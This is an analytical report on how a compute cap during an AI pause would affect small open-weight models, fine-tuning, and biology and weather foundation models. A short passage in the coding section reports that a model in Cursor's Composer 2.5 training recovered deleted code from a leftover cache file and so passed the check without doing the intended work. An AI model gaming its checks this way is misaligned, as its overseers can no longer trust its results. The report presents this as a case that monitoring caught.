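| LM Arena (people vote for the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. LM Arena shows the longest lag, which fits this warning because it relies on people's preferences rather than a fixed set of questions. But small models were gaining about 125 LM Arena points a year, while the frontier gained 80.

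The size limit also assumes short texts of about 8,000 tokens. A reasoning model can produce 20,000 tokens for one answer, and storing them would take 15 GiB under Epoch AI's assumptions. That would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters, though there are ways to save memory.

A limit on graphics-card memory differs from a cap on training compute, but one model in Epoch AI's data, Qwen3-30B-A3B, meets both. Its pre-training took less than 10^24 FLOP, and after an update in July 2025 it scored 53 on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's o1, a leading model when it came out in December 2024, scored 52. Qwen3-30B-A3B was slightly behind o1 on GPQA Diamond, at 71% to 75%.

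### The lag of larger open-weight models

The best open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they had been an average of four months behind since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the frontier model was not significantly better. The average lag rose to six months when the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. The gap averaged 8 ECI points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

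*How far behind are open models?* reaches a less favourable result by separating public benchmarks from private ones. It measures how long open models took to match closed models' scores on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, similar to Epoch AI's estimate, and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The analysts suspect that open-model developers train towards the public tests, and guess that the lag on real work is longer still.

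The lag estimated from private benchmarks may be somewhat too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and a faulty setup can lower the models' scores. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the analysis counts as private. Later tests in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found lags of 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity and about 7 months for reasoning about furniture assembly, which fall between the two estimates.

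Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models matched the first leading closed model of each era in about half the time it took in the era before. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But closed companies had released better models by then, so this measure can improve while the distance to the current leader stays the same or grows. The private-benchmark analysis finds that the gap has grown since January 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four.

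These lags describe models too large for MIRI's cap, but Epoch AI's data allow a rough estimate for smaller ones. Alibaba's hosted version of Qwen3.5 35B A3B, from February 2026, scored 144.9 on the ECI. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the small model was at least ten months behind. By the same strict comparison, Kimi K2.5 was between five and six months behind GPT-5. Models under a 10^24 cap therefore seem to lag by several months more than the best open-weight models, though the uncertainty is large because the small model's plausible range is 141 to 151. The scores also come mostly from public benchmarks, which probably make open models look better than they are.

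### What people use small models for

The clearest advantage of small models is that people can run them on their own machines, without sending data to another company. In April 2026, Willison ran Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B from a 16.8-gigabyte file at about 25 tokens a second, which is fast enough to read along with (Willison, *Qwen3.6-27B*, 2026). Alibaba said the model surpassed an 807-gigabyte model at coding. Google's Gemma 4 12B needs about 6.7 gigabytes in compressed form, so it can run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

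Towards AI's *TAI #208* recommends Gemma 4 12B for limited jobs, such as inspecting, tagging and extracting information from private documents. The model scored only 18.2% on Terminal-Bench Hard and does badly when it attempts difficult factual questions from memory. Document processing avoids the second weakness because the facts are in the document.

Some programmers use slightly larger models for routine coding. One commenter on *How far behind are open models?* had access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 27B but sometimes chose Qwen. It handled the boring parts but needed close supervision, which the commenter found useful for keeping up with the code. This is only one person's experience, but it plausibly shows that the most capable model available isn't always the best choice.

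Price matters most when a task is simple and someone has to do it millions of times. Suppose a company wants to tag ten million documents, each 1,000 tokens long, with 100 tokens of output for each. At standard prices, without discounts or long reasoning, Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $120,000, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol $30,000, and Qwen3.8 27B $8,000. At the median price for a model of Qwen's size, the job would cost about $1,700. If the small model tags the documents accurately enough, the better models add little for the extra money.

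The saving is smaller on hard tasks. Qwen3.8 27B uses so many tokens that it costs $3.53 per task on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, compared with $26.54 for Claude Fable 5.2. It is still about seven times cheaper, but it scores less than a third as much and takes nearly half an hour per task. Checking and redoing failed work could easily use up the saving. The model is faster with less reasoning, but its score falls to 16 at the low setting and 10 with no reasoning.

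Governments and public institutions have other reasons to want models of their own, including control over the system and better support for their languages. Japan's LLM-jp-4 and South Korea's A.X K2 are examples of such models. There is little evidence that these models serve their users better than the frozen frontier models would, and the Intelligence Index can't show whether they do because it tests mainly in English. A strong closed model may well write better Japanese than a small national one. The case for a national model is stronger where the law requires data to stay inside a government's own systems, or where officials don't want to depend on a foreign supplier.

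Open-weight models are heavily used. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts them, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That figure doesn't separate small models from large ones, and heavy use doesn't prove quality. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, scores higher on their own benchmarks.

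Users also notice weaknesses that a single score doesn't show. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) finds that open models are less reliable with long texts, so users have to restart agent sessions more often. He expects them to struggle most with specialised work in fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where training data is more private than it is for coding. His comments concern the leading open models, and there is little reason to expect smaller ones to do better.

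Direct tests of mid-size models on real jobs are scarce. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none, including those at the frontier, met the demanding standard that Epoch AI expects of its staff. For now, the evidence that small models perform well is strongest for narrow tasks where a person or a simple program can check the result.

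## What could fine-tuning add while the cap holds?

Small models do best on narrow jobs, and a developer can improve a model at one of these by fine-tuning it instead of training a new one from scratch. Because fine-tuning starts from a finished model, it usually takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. MIRI would allow fine-tuning of even the largest pre-pause models, up to 10^23 FLOP per run.

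That limit hardly matters for a small open-weight model. Google pre-trained Gemma 3 4B with 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, so a developer could use as much compute again on further training and still be just under the limit. The resulting model would run on a hospital's own computer. But a small model starts out far less capable than frontier models, whether it predates the pause or is newly trained under the cap.

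Large open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5 start much closer to the frontier but are harder to work with. K2.5 uses only 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token, but all 1.04 trillion must be held in memory, which takes about 1,040 gigabytes at one byte each. Scher and colleagues would require a declared, monitored facility for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. Training takes much more memory than storing the parameters, so anyone who wanted to change all of K2.5's parameters would probably have to work in such a facility, even for a short run.

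A closed model can be fine-tuned only through its owner. Some AI companies have let customers upload their data to train a private, adapted version of the model. These customers depend on the company to keep the service going. The draft would apply the same limit to the owner's training run. If a closed model had 200 billion active parameters, the limit would allow about 83 billion tokens of further training. The comparisons below all involve fine-tunes of open-weight models, so any estimate of the gain from fine-tuning closed models is mostly guesswork.

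### Four methods and what they cost

In **supervised fine-tuning**, the developer collects examples of a task with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers. This takes the usual six operations per active parameter per token. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a worked example for a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Training it three times on 46,000 solutions, each about 4,200 tokens long, takes 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 running at half its rated speed could do that in about 14 hours.

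**Low-rank adapters** reduce the memory and compute that fine-tuning needs by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small add-on. Suppose one block of a model is a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of 16.8 million numbers. The developer can represent the change to that grid as the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold only 131,000 numbers. The 16 is the adapter's rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. Adapters mainly save memory. They cut compute by only about a third, because every token still has to pass through the whole model.

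**Continued pre-training** is more next-token prediction, but on text from one field, such as medical journals or computer code. It can be expensive because the text may run to many billions of tokens. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, 100 billion tokens would take:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) ≈ 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP

This fits under a 10^23 limit, though under MIRI's draft it would need approval from inspectors because it is above 10^22. A trillion tokens would take 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP and would be illegal. The limit allows at most about 450 billion tokens, or 3% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. That is probably enough for most specialist fields other than coding, since they don't have a trillion tokens of good text.

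**Reinforcement learning** works best on tasks with answers that software can check, such as a calculation or a program that has to pass tests. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts eight operations per active parameter per token for generating an attempt and training on it. Developers often also compare the model with an earlier copy to stop it from drifting too far, which adds another two. At these rates, a limit of 10^23 operations would let a model of V3's size produce roughly 270 to 340 billion tokens of attempts, or about 30 million attempts if each took 10,000 tokens.

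Developers often combine these methods. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, gave three copies of a small Qwen model different amounts of continued pre-training on code, then trained each with the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after the pre-training also earned higher rewards, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

### Which training runs would the limit stop?

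The amount of compute used in post-training varies enormously. The table shows how a 10^23 limit would affect some real training runs and the two calculated examples.

| Further training | Estimated FLOP | Compared with a 10^23 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 7-billion-parameter mathematics model | 3.6 × 10^19 | 0.04% |
| Reinforcement learning for Phi-4-reasoning | 4 × 10^19 | 0.04% |
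| 100 billion tokens, 37 billion active parameters | 2.2 × 10^22 | 22% |
| Reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 1.5 × 10^23 | 1.5 times |
| 1 trillion tokens, 37 billion active parameters | 2.2 × 10^23 | 2.2 times |
| Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times |
| All of Cursor's training for Composer 2 | About 1.7 × 10^25 | 170 times |

The estimates for Phi-4-reasoning, Llama-Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1 come from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is the encouraging example for a pause because it did well on benchmarks after very little reinforcement learning. But Microsoft had first trained it on reasoning generated by OpenAI's stronger o3-mini. Nvidia likewise used DeepSeek-R1's outputs to prepare Llama-Nemotron Ultra.

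The Composer 2 figure is rough because it rests on a remark by Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, that only about a quarter of the compute behind the model came from its base, Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported the remark. If Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for K2.5 is right, Cursor's own share was about three times that, which is too much even for a 10^25 limit.

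Renting enough H100 time for 10^23 FLOP costs about $110,000. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million rather than $0.1 million on reinforcement learning was enough to get huge gains. MIRI's limit would hold developers to about $0.1 million.

However, stopping a run early loses less than a proportional share of the benefit. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The limit would have ended that run about a sixth of the way through, but accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much of the improvement came early.

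Users could also make up for some of the missing training by letting the model reason for longer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more inference typically took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If that relationship holds for other models, ten times more inference would make up for about a 100-fold cut in reinforcement learning. Answers would be slower and more expensive, but a cap on training wouldn't stop users from running the model for longer.

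### Medical models

The broadest recent comparison is *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. The models included several pairs of a medical model and the general model it came from. Nineteen benchmarks have tasks whose answers software can verify, such as exam questions and dosage calculations. The remaining 11 are open-ended, and other AI models grade the answers. The scores below are win rates, which summarise how a model ranks against the others across the benchmarks.

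| Model | Type | Verifiable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | General | 0.321 | Not tested |
| MedGemma 4B | Medical fine-tune | 0.378 | Not tested |
| Gemma 3 27B | General | 0.461 | Not tested |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical fine-tune | 0.502 | Not tested |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B Thinking | General | 0.603 | 0.516 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | Medical fine-tune | 0.598 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.1 (medium) | General, closed | 0.640 | 0.624 |
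| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | General, closed | 0.663 | 0.471 |

Google's MedGemma models beat the Gemma models they came from, but fine-tuning closed only about a fifth of the gap to GPT-5.1. Baichuan-M3, which the Chinese company Baichuan built from a much stronger model, did better. It clearly beat Gemini 3 Pro Preview on open-ended tasks, but not GPT-5.1, and it was noticeably cheaper to run than its base model because it used fewer reasoning tokens. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview date from late 2025, so a pause that began now would freeze the frontier at a considerably higher level.

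The advantage of fine-tuning depends partly on whether the model has to answer from memory. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared a general 4-billion-parameter model with a medical one of the same size, using the same prompts and settings. The medical model answered 53.3% of questions correctly and the general one 46.4%. Neither model improved significantly when it could look up explanations from another set of medical questions.

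*MedMeta* (2026) found a different pattern when models had to write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. MedGemma did better than Gemma from memory, but the difference mostly disappeared when both were given the source material. The results probably differ because the documents in *MedMeta* contained the information the models needed, while explanations of other exam questions often wouldn't. A hospital with good records and a good search system might therefore gain little from a medical fine-tune.

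General models also do well on tasks that need broad judgement. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tests whether models can critically appraise biomedical research. Several general models matched or beat the biomedical versions made from them, and the general GPT-4.1 got 49% of the questions exactly right. In *MEDSYN* (2026), which tests diagnosis in complicated cases, medical models averaged 64.1% in cardiology and respiratory medicine, compared with 60.0% for closed general models and 46.2% for open general models about ten times their size. But the closed general models were the most consistent across the eight specialties.

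Fine-tuning can even make a model worse in its own field. UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, did worse than the general version on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms. According to *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), the training made the model rely too heavily on the internal components that respond to jargon, but did not reorganise what the model knew.

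### Coding and biology

Coding shows how far fine-tuning can go when the developer has good data, automatic checks and a lot of compute. Cursor built Composer 2 by pre-training Kimi K2.5 further on code, then using reinforcement learning in a copy of the software its customers use. This training raised the model's score from 36.0 to 61.3 on CursorBench, the company's private test based on its engineers' real work. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 63.9. Composer 2 was therefore about as good at this work as the best general models, and it was also much cheaper to run.

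Composer 2's lead over Kimi K2.5 was smaller on public tests than on CursorBench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which asks models to fix bugs in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor tested it but 73.0 when Moonshot did. Part of the large gain on CursorBench probably comes from training on the same kind of request, with the same tools, as the test. This makes CursorBench less trustworthy as a general ranking, but Cursor trained the model to handle those requests for its customers. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, also did well in outside testing, ranking third on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index.

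Automatic checks have problems too, because a model can sometimes pass them without doing the intended work. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from working programs and rewarded the model for rebuilding them. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code (Cursor, *Introducing Composer 2.5*). Cursor noticed because it was monitoring the runs, but a small team might miss it.

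In biology, fine-tuned models often fit their training examples too closely. For *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 models by connecting small language models to existing models of DNA, RNA and proteins. They tested each on cases like those in its training data and on unfamiliar ones, such as a disease absent from that data.

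One task was to predict how a genetic variant leads to disease. More supervised fine-tuning raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 68% to about 90% on familiar molecular networks. On unfamiliar networks, its score peaked at around 73% after two to four passes through the data, then fell back to 68%. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss. With eight passes in total, Fesser and colleagues got the best results on unfamiliar networks, about 78%, by using one to three passes for supervised fine-tuning and the rest for reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 71%.

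These experiments compare small models with one another, so they don't show whether any of these models would beat a frontier model. They suggest that a research group would often gain more from better data and a better mix of methods than from a higher FLOP limit. The reinforcement learning worked best with rank-16 low-rank adapters, which suit groups whose hardware has little memory.

The comparisons favour a fine-tune when its developer has data that general models weren't trained on, when software can check the answers, and when the task is narrow enough for training to cover most of what users will ask. A general model is the safer choice for work that combines many kinds of knowledge, or when the user can give it the relevant documents.

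### Would a fine-tune last longer in a pause?

A common objection to fine-tuning is that the next general model soon makes it obsolete. Warner and colleagues left most medical models out of their comparison because they were badly outdated. The same could happen to fine-tuned coding models. On CursorBench, Claude Opus gained 10 points between versions 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT gained 7 between 5.2 and 5.4. Three or four gains of that size would match the 25 points that Cursor added to Kimi K2.5.

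In a pause, those updates would stop. A fine-tuned model that beat the frozen frontier models at some job would keep its lead until someone used them better or fine-tuned them too. This changes which projects are worth doing. Suppose a group of hospitals spends $2 million on a model, mostly to pay doctors to write and check examples, and the model saves $1 million a year. The hospitals lose $1 million if a better general model replaces theirs after one year, but gain $3 million if theirs lasts five years.

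The argument is weaker for small fine-tunes, because developers could still release new general models below the cap. On Medmarks' verifiable tasks, Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.552, while Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general model, scored 0.559. Qwen3 30B-A3B fits under MIRI's cap, so new general models could also overtake small fine-tunes during a pause. However, Baichuan-M2 stayed ahead on open-ended tasks, by 0.476 to 0.413, and developers could fine-tune the newer model instead.

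Fine-tunes of the largest open-weight models would be safer from replacement, but further gains depend on how much more a fixed base model can learn. Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find, in which case progress would eventually stall. But Cursor's Composer 2 seems to have learned to solve new problems, since training raised both its average score and its best score across several attempts. Cursor then trained Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint with 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and it improved substantially on Composer 2.

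Cursor achieved this with far more compute than MIRI would allow, and partly with new training methods, which inspectors might not approve. Composer 2.5 would also already exist when a pause began, so a new coding fine-tune would have to beat it. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, rather than relying on K2.5 indefinitely. This takes ten times as much total compute, which any of the caps considered here would probably forbid.

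## Would the cap hold back scientific models?

A scientific foundation model learns from data such as protein sequences, genomes or weather records, much as a language model learns from text. Researchers can then adapt it to many tasks in its field. These models usually need far less compute than chatbots. A 10^24 FLOP cap would rule out new models as large as the three biggest in the table below but allow nearly everything else.

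### Compute used so far

| Model | Field | Training compute (FLOP) | Lowest cap that would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 40B | Genomes | 2.25 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| EDEN 28B | Genomes | 1.95 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| ESM3 98B | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| xTrimo 100B | Proteins | 6.0 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| ESMC 6B | Proteins | 2.4 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| Evo 2 7B | Genomes | 9.4 × 10^22 | 10^23 |
| AlphaFold 3 | Protein structure | About 5.5 × 10^22 | 10^23 |
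| GraphCast | Weather | About 8.5 × 10^21 | 10^22 |
| Aurora | Weather | About 6 × 10^21 | 10^22 |
| ProtBERT | Proteins | 6.0 × 10^21 | 10^22 |
| GenCast | Weather | About 2.5 × 10^21 | 10^22 |
| BrainLM 111M | Brain scans | 2.1 × 10^20 | 10^22 |
| CellFlux | Microscope images of cells | 7.8 × 10^18 | 10^22 |

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) estimates the training compute of Evo 2 40B, ESM3 and xTrimo. The total for the smaller Evo 2 is calculated from its 6.5 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens, using the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The EDEN figure comes from its developer, the British company Basecamp Research. The ESMC 6B figure comes from the model card *ESMC 6B hf*, published by Biohub, a research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. The CellFlux estimate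 appears in *Simplifying, Scaling, and Saturating Flow Matching for Cell Microscopy* (2026).

The figures for AlphaFold 3 and the weather models are rougher because they combine the developers' reported hardware and training time with an assumption that the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed. For example, Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on 32 Google TPU v4 chips for about four weeks. At full speed the total would be 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, so GraphCast could be above or below a 10^22 threshold.

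ESM3's training compute was 7% above a 10^24 FLOP cap. Its training data held 771 billion tokens, and a single pass through them would have taken about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The reported total implies more than two passes, so the developer could have met the cap by repeating less of the data. Evo 2 40B and EDEN would have needed bigger cuts. A model of EDEN's size reaches the cap after about 6 trillion tokens, and Basecamp trained EDEN on 9.7 trillion.

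Most biology models are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only a small subset have compute estimates, which range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. About a fifth of all the models are fine-tunes of earlier ones, most often the ESM-2 protein models.

The cap could matter more as models grow. In an earlier dataset, Epoch AI found that training compute was rising 3.7-fold a year for the largest protein language models and 2.2-fold a year for the largest specialised protein models, such as AlphaFold. At those rates, a successor to ESMC 6B would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over a year, and a successor to AlphaFold 3 in nearly four years. These estimates are very uncertain, and compute growth for the largest models may have slowed. None of the 2026 models in the table used more compute than Evo 2 40B, from early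 2025.

### Where larger models still do better

The best evidence that scale improves scientific models comes from proteins. Biohub trained its ESMC models to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, then tested how well they had learned which amino acids touch when a protein folds. *ESM Cambrian* reports that precision on this test rose steadily as training compute multiplied, with no sign of diminishing returns up to 6 billion parameters. A 10^24 cap would allow about four times as much compute as ESMC 6B used, so these models could still improve somewhat with scale during a pause.

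The better representations also helped with predicting protein structures. Biohub built a structure-prediction model, ESMFold2, on top of ESMC and reports that it matched or beat AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins bind to one another and how antibodies bind to their targets. The pass rate on the antibody test was 50% for ESMFold2 and 47% for AlphaFold 3, according to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*. ESMFold2 used a single sequence, while AlphaFold 3 also needed a set of related sequences for comparison.

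Latent Space's *ESM* is partly right to present this as a victory for scale over specialised design. But the same article reports that the training data included structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, so some of the new model's skill came from an older specialised model. The new model's lead on antibodies was also only three percentage points, and it used roughly four times AlphaFold 3's compute.

Genome models also improve with size. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 40B, which took 24 times as much compute as Evo 2 7B, was better at recognising harmful deletions in some small RNA genes, and that its scores tracked RNA decay more closely. When the models generated long stretches of bacterial DNA, nearly 70% of the genes from Evo 2 40B resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for Evo 1, the previous generation. Evo 2 40B used about 180 times as much compute as Evo 1, but it also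 had a new architecture and much more varied data, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from compute.

Evo 2's developers may have found a way to get most of the benefit from a smaller model. Their code repository now includes a 20-billion-parameter version, which they advertise as having "40B-level performance with double the speed". A developer could train a model of that size on 8.3 trillion tokens before reaching 10^24 FLOP. But if the 20-billion-parameter version got its ability from the larger one, developers could use the same method during a pause only with larger models that already existed.

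Researchers can also get better results by running a model with more compute. Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2 to design DNA with a chosen pattern of open and closed regions. At each step, Evo 2 generated many short pieces, two other models scored them, and the software kept the best two. With 30 or more candidates per step, the designs scored about 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and scores rose with the logarithm of compute. ESMFold2 predicts antibody structures much better with more compute per prediction.

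### When data or method matters more

Epoch AI considers data, rather than compute, the main bottleneck for biology models. Brain imaging is an example, because every new recording requires a person in a scanner. In *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models*, Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 63,401 recordings of brain activity and tested them on 12 tasks, such as predicting age or diagnosing autism. With compute held equal, extra data improved results more than a larger model did on eight tasks. The other four showed no clear difference.

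The best model in the comparison had 10 million parameters and took 2 × 10^18 FLOP to train. On average, it did better on unfamiliar datasets than BrainLM 111M, which used about 100 times as much compute. In one dataset, its age predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with true age, against 0.50 for BrainLM's. But BrainLM was better at recognising Alzheimer's disease, with 76% accuracy against 67%. Both models used far less than 10^22 FLOP, so none of the caps would affect this work.

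A better training task can also make up for a large shortfall in scale. Bacteria switch their genes on and off through stretches of DNA called promoters, and genome models have done poorly at identifying which promoters respond to the same signals. Dufault, Xu and Moses (2026), in *C3P*, trained a model to match each promoter with the protein whose production it controls. They suspected that predicting every letter of a promoter was the wrong task, since many letters change during evolution without affecting what the promoter does.

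Their model had 100 million parameters, but it scored about nine times as high as Evo 2 7B at grouping related *E. coli* promoters. Both scores were low (0.058 and 0.006 out of 1). The small model also learned from a larger existing protein model, and Evo 2 can do many things that it can't. Still, someone who cares about bacterial gene regulation would gain much more from this method than from a larger version of Evo 2.

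General improvements in model design have similar effects. In *ProtModernBERT*, Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues (2026) applied newer language-model techniques to proteins. Their model matched or came close to ProtBERT on several tasks with about a tenth of the compute. ESM2-150M was usually better than both, with less than a sixth of ProtBERT's compute. Martínez and colleagues suspect that ESM2's developers chose their data and training method well.

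Biological datasets also contain a lot of repetition. Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Biologists*, explain that many protein sequences are near-copies from closely related species, and that a few well-studied groups of organisms dominate the databases. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Data Pruning for Pretraining Biological Foundation Models at Scale*, found that models trained on 200,000 sequences selected as especially informative did better than models trained on random samples ten times as large, for both RNA and proteins. This comparison was with random samples rather than the full datasets, so it doesn't show that developers could discard most of their data without making their models worse.

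The shortage of data might not last. *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models* (Munsamy, Ayres et al., 2026) attributes slow progress in designing medicines to a lack of diverse biological data. The team trained EDEN on DNA from more than a million newly found species. Basecamp Research (2026) plans to expand known genetic diversity 100-fold in under two years. Biohub, two US government bodies and other funders have separately committed nearly $2 billion to collecting data for models of disease.

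If these projects succeed, the cap will become a much tighter limit. Suppose Basecamp collects 100 times the 9.7 trillion tokens it used for EDEN. Under a 10^24 cap, a model trained once on all of it could have only about 170 million parameters, compared with EDEN's 28 billion. A model of EDEN's size could be trained on less than 1% of the collection. Careful data selection would help, but even if the cap does little to hold back biology in the first year of a pause, it could hold it back a good deal more by the fifth.

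### Inspections and exemptions

ESMC 6B, Evo 2 7B and AlphaFold 3 all fall between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's draft would require approval and monitoring. Most academic projects fall below that range, as do the weather models if the estimates above are right.

Some small projects would still have to use a monitored facility because of the computing power of their clusters. Martínez and colleagues trained ProtModernBERT on 96 A100 chips in 20 hours. Training took less than 10^21 FLOP, but those chips together have the computing power of about 30 H100s, and the draft would require monitoring for any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The team could have used fewer chips for longer, or rented time in a facility that was already monitored. GraphCast's 32 chips would fall below the threshold because together they equal only about nine H100s.

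A group that uses public protein sequences should easily be able to show American and Chinese inspectors all its training code and data. This would be much harder for Basecamp, whose main advantage over competitors is its private collection of DNA, or for a drug company with years of unpublished experiments. Sharing patient records would also raise privacy problems, although the brain-imaging models are so small that their developers wouldn't need approval.

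The draft's restrictions on new training methods might hold back scientific models more than the inspections would. ProtModernBERT got its savings from a newer architecture, and the promoter model worked because its developers invented a different training task. A group with a promising method for training DNA models might have to show that the method wouldn't also help someone train a better chatbot. That could be difficult, since many of these methods started in language or image models.

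An exemption for medical technology could solve several of these problems, but the largest biology models don't fit it neatly. EDEN has a reasonable claim to the exemption because its developers aim to design treatments. Evo 2, however, is a general model of DNA that researchers also use to study farm animals. Like language models, it can pick up a new pattern from examples in its prompt, and one group found that it did this better than Qwen3 models of similar size (Arc Institute, *Evo 2*, 2026). Evo 2 is far from a general assistant, but a cautious inspector might hesitate to call a much larger successor narrow.

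Without an exemption, nobody could train that successor, but researchers could keep using and adapting Evo 2. The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for modifying older models would allow Evo 2 40B about 410 billion more tokens of training, and the first 41 billion would need no approval. Many useful adaptations need far less training. For example, one pass through the genomes of 10,000 viruses that infect bacteria, each about 5,400 letters long, takes around 10^19 FLOP. Researchers have also used Evo 2 to train a compact model for studying how DNA folds inside cells, which cut the time and memory needed by a factor of 500.

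### Models that could help make pathogens

A lenient rule for biology would be risky because the same knowledge that helps a model design a treatment might help someone design a dangerous virus or toxin. Epoch AI found documented safeguards against such misuse in 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of the other biology models in its database. About 23% of all the models have downloadable parameters.

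As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Later tests showed that the model's attempts at human viral proteins were effectively random. But Brixi and colleagues warn that further training on a specific task could undo this protection. Such training would usually fall far below the level at which MIRI's inspectors get involved.

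A FLOP cap is therefore a poor tool for preventing biological misuse. It would stop the largest general models of biology, but a small model trained on dangerous data could stay under every limit. Controls on the data, on who can download a model, and on companies that make DNA to order would address the risk more directly. MIRI designed its cap mainly to prevent superintelligence, so this isn't really a design failure, but a government would need other rules for biology however it regulated chatbots.

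Governments might also be stricter about biology than about other fields, as President Biden's 2023 order on AI was. It set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. The threshold for general models was a thousand times higher. If a pause agreement used the lower figure as a cap, it would block new models the size of ESMC 6B as well as the three largest, though Evo 2 7B would just fit under it.

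### Do scientific models need better general ones?

Even a generous exemption for scientific models might achieve less than expected, because scientists increasingly use them through general AI agents. An agent can read the literature, choose a tool, run it, and compare the result with other data. Cai and colleagues describe two such systems, Biomni and the Virtual Biotech, that use biological foundation models. In June 2026, Basecamp Research made EDEN's antibiotic and vaccine design models available in Claude Science, Anthropic's product for researchers.

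Scientific models and general agents do different jobs. AlphaFold can predict the structure of a protein that nobody has studied, which a general agent can't do by combining ordinary software. Given that structure, the agent can compare it with known ones and plan follow-up experiments. Cai and colleagues add that current agents are still unreliable on realistic analysis tasks.

That unreliability could cancel much of the benefit of a better specialised model. Suppose an analysis has ten steps and the system gets each one right 90% of the time, so it completes the whole analysis correctly about 35% of the time. If a new protein model raises one step to 99%, the overall success rate rises only to 38%. If a better agent raises the other nine steps to 99%, it rises to 82%. A cap that allowed the better protein model but prevented the better agent would therefore hold back science, even if it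 didn't restrict any scientific models.

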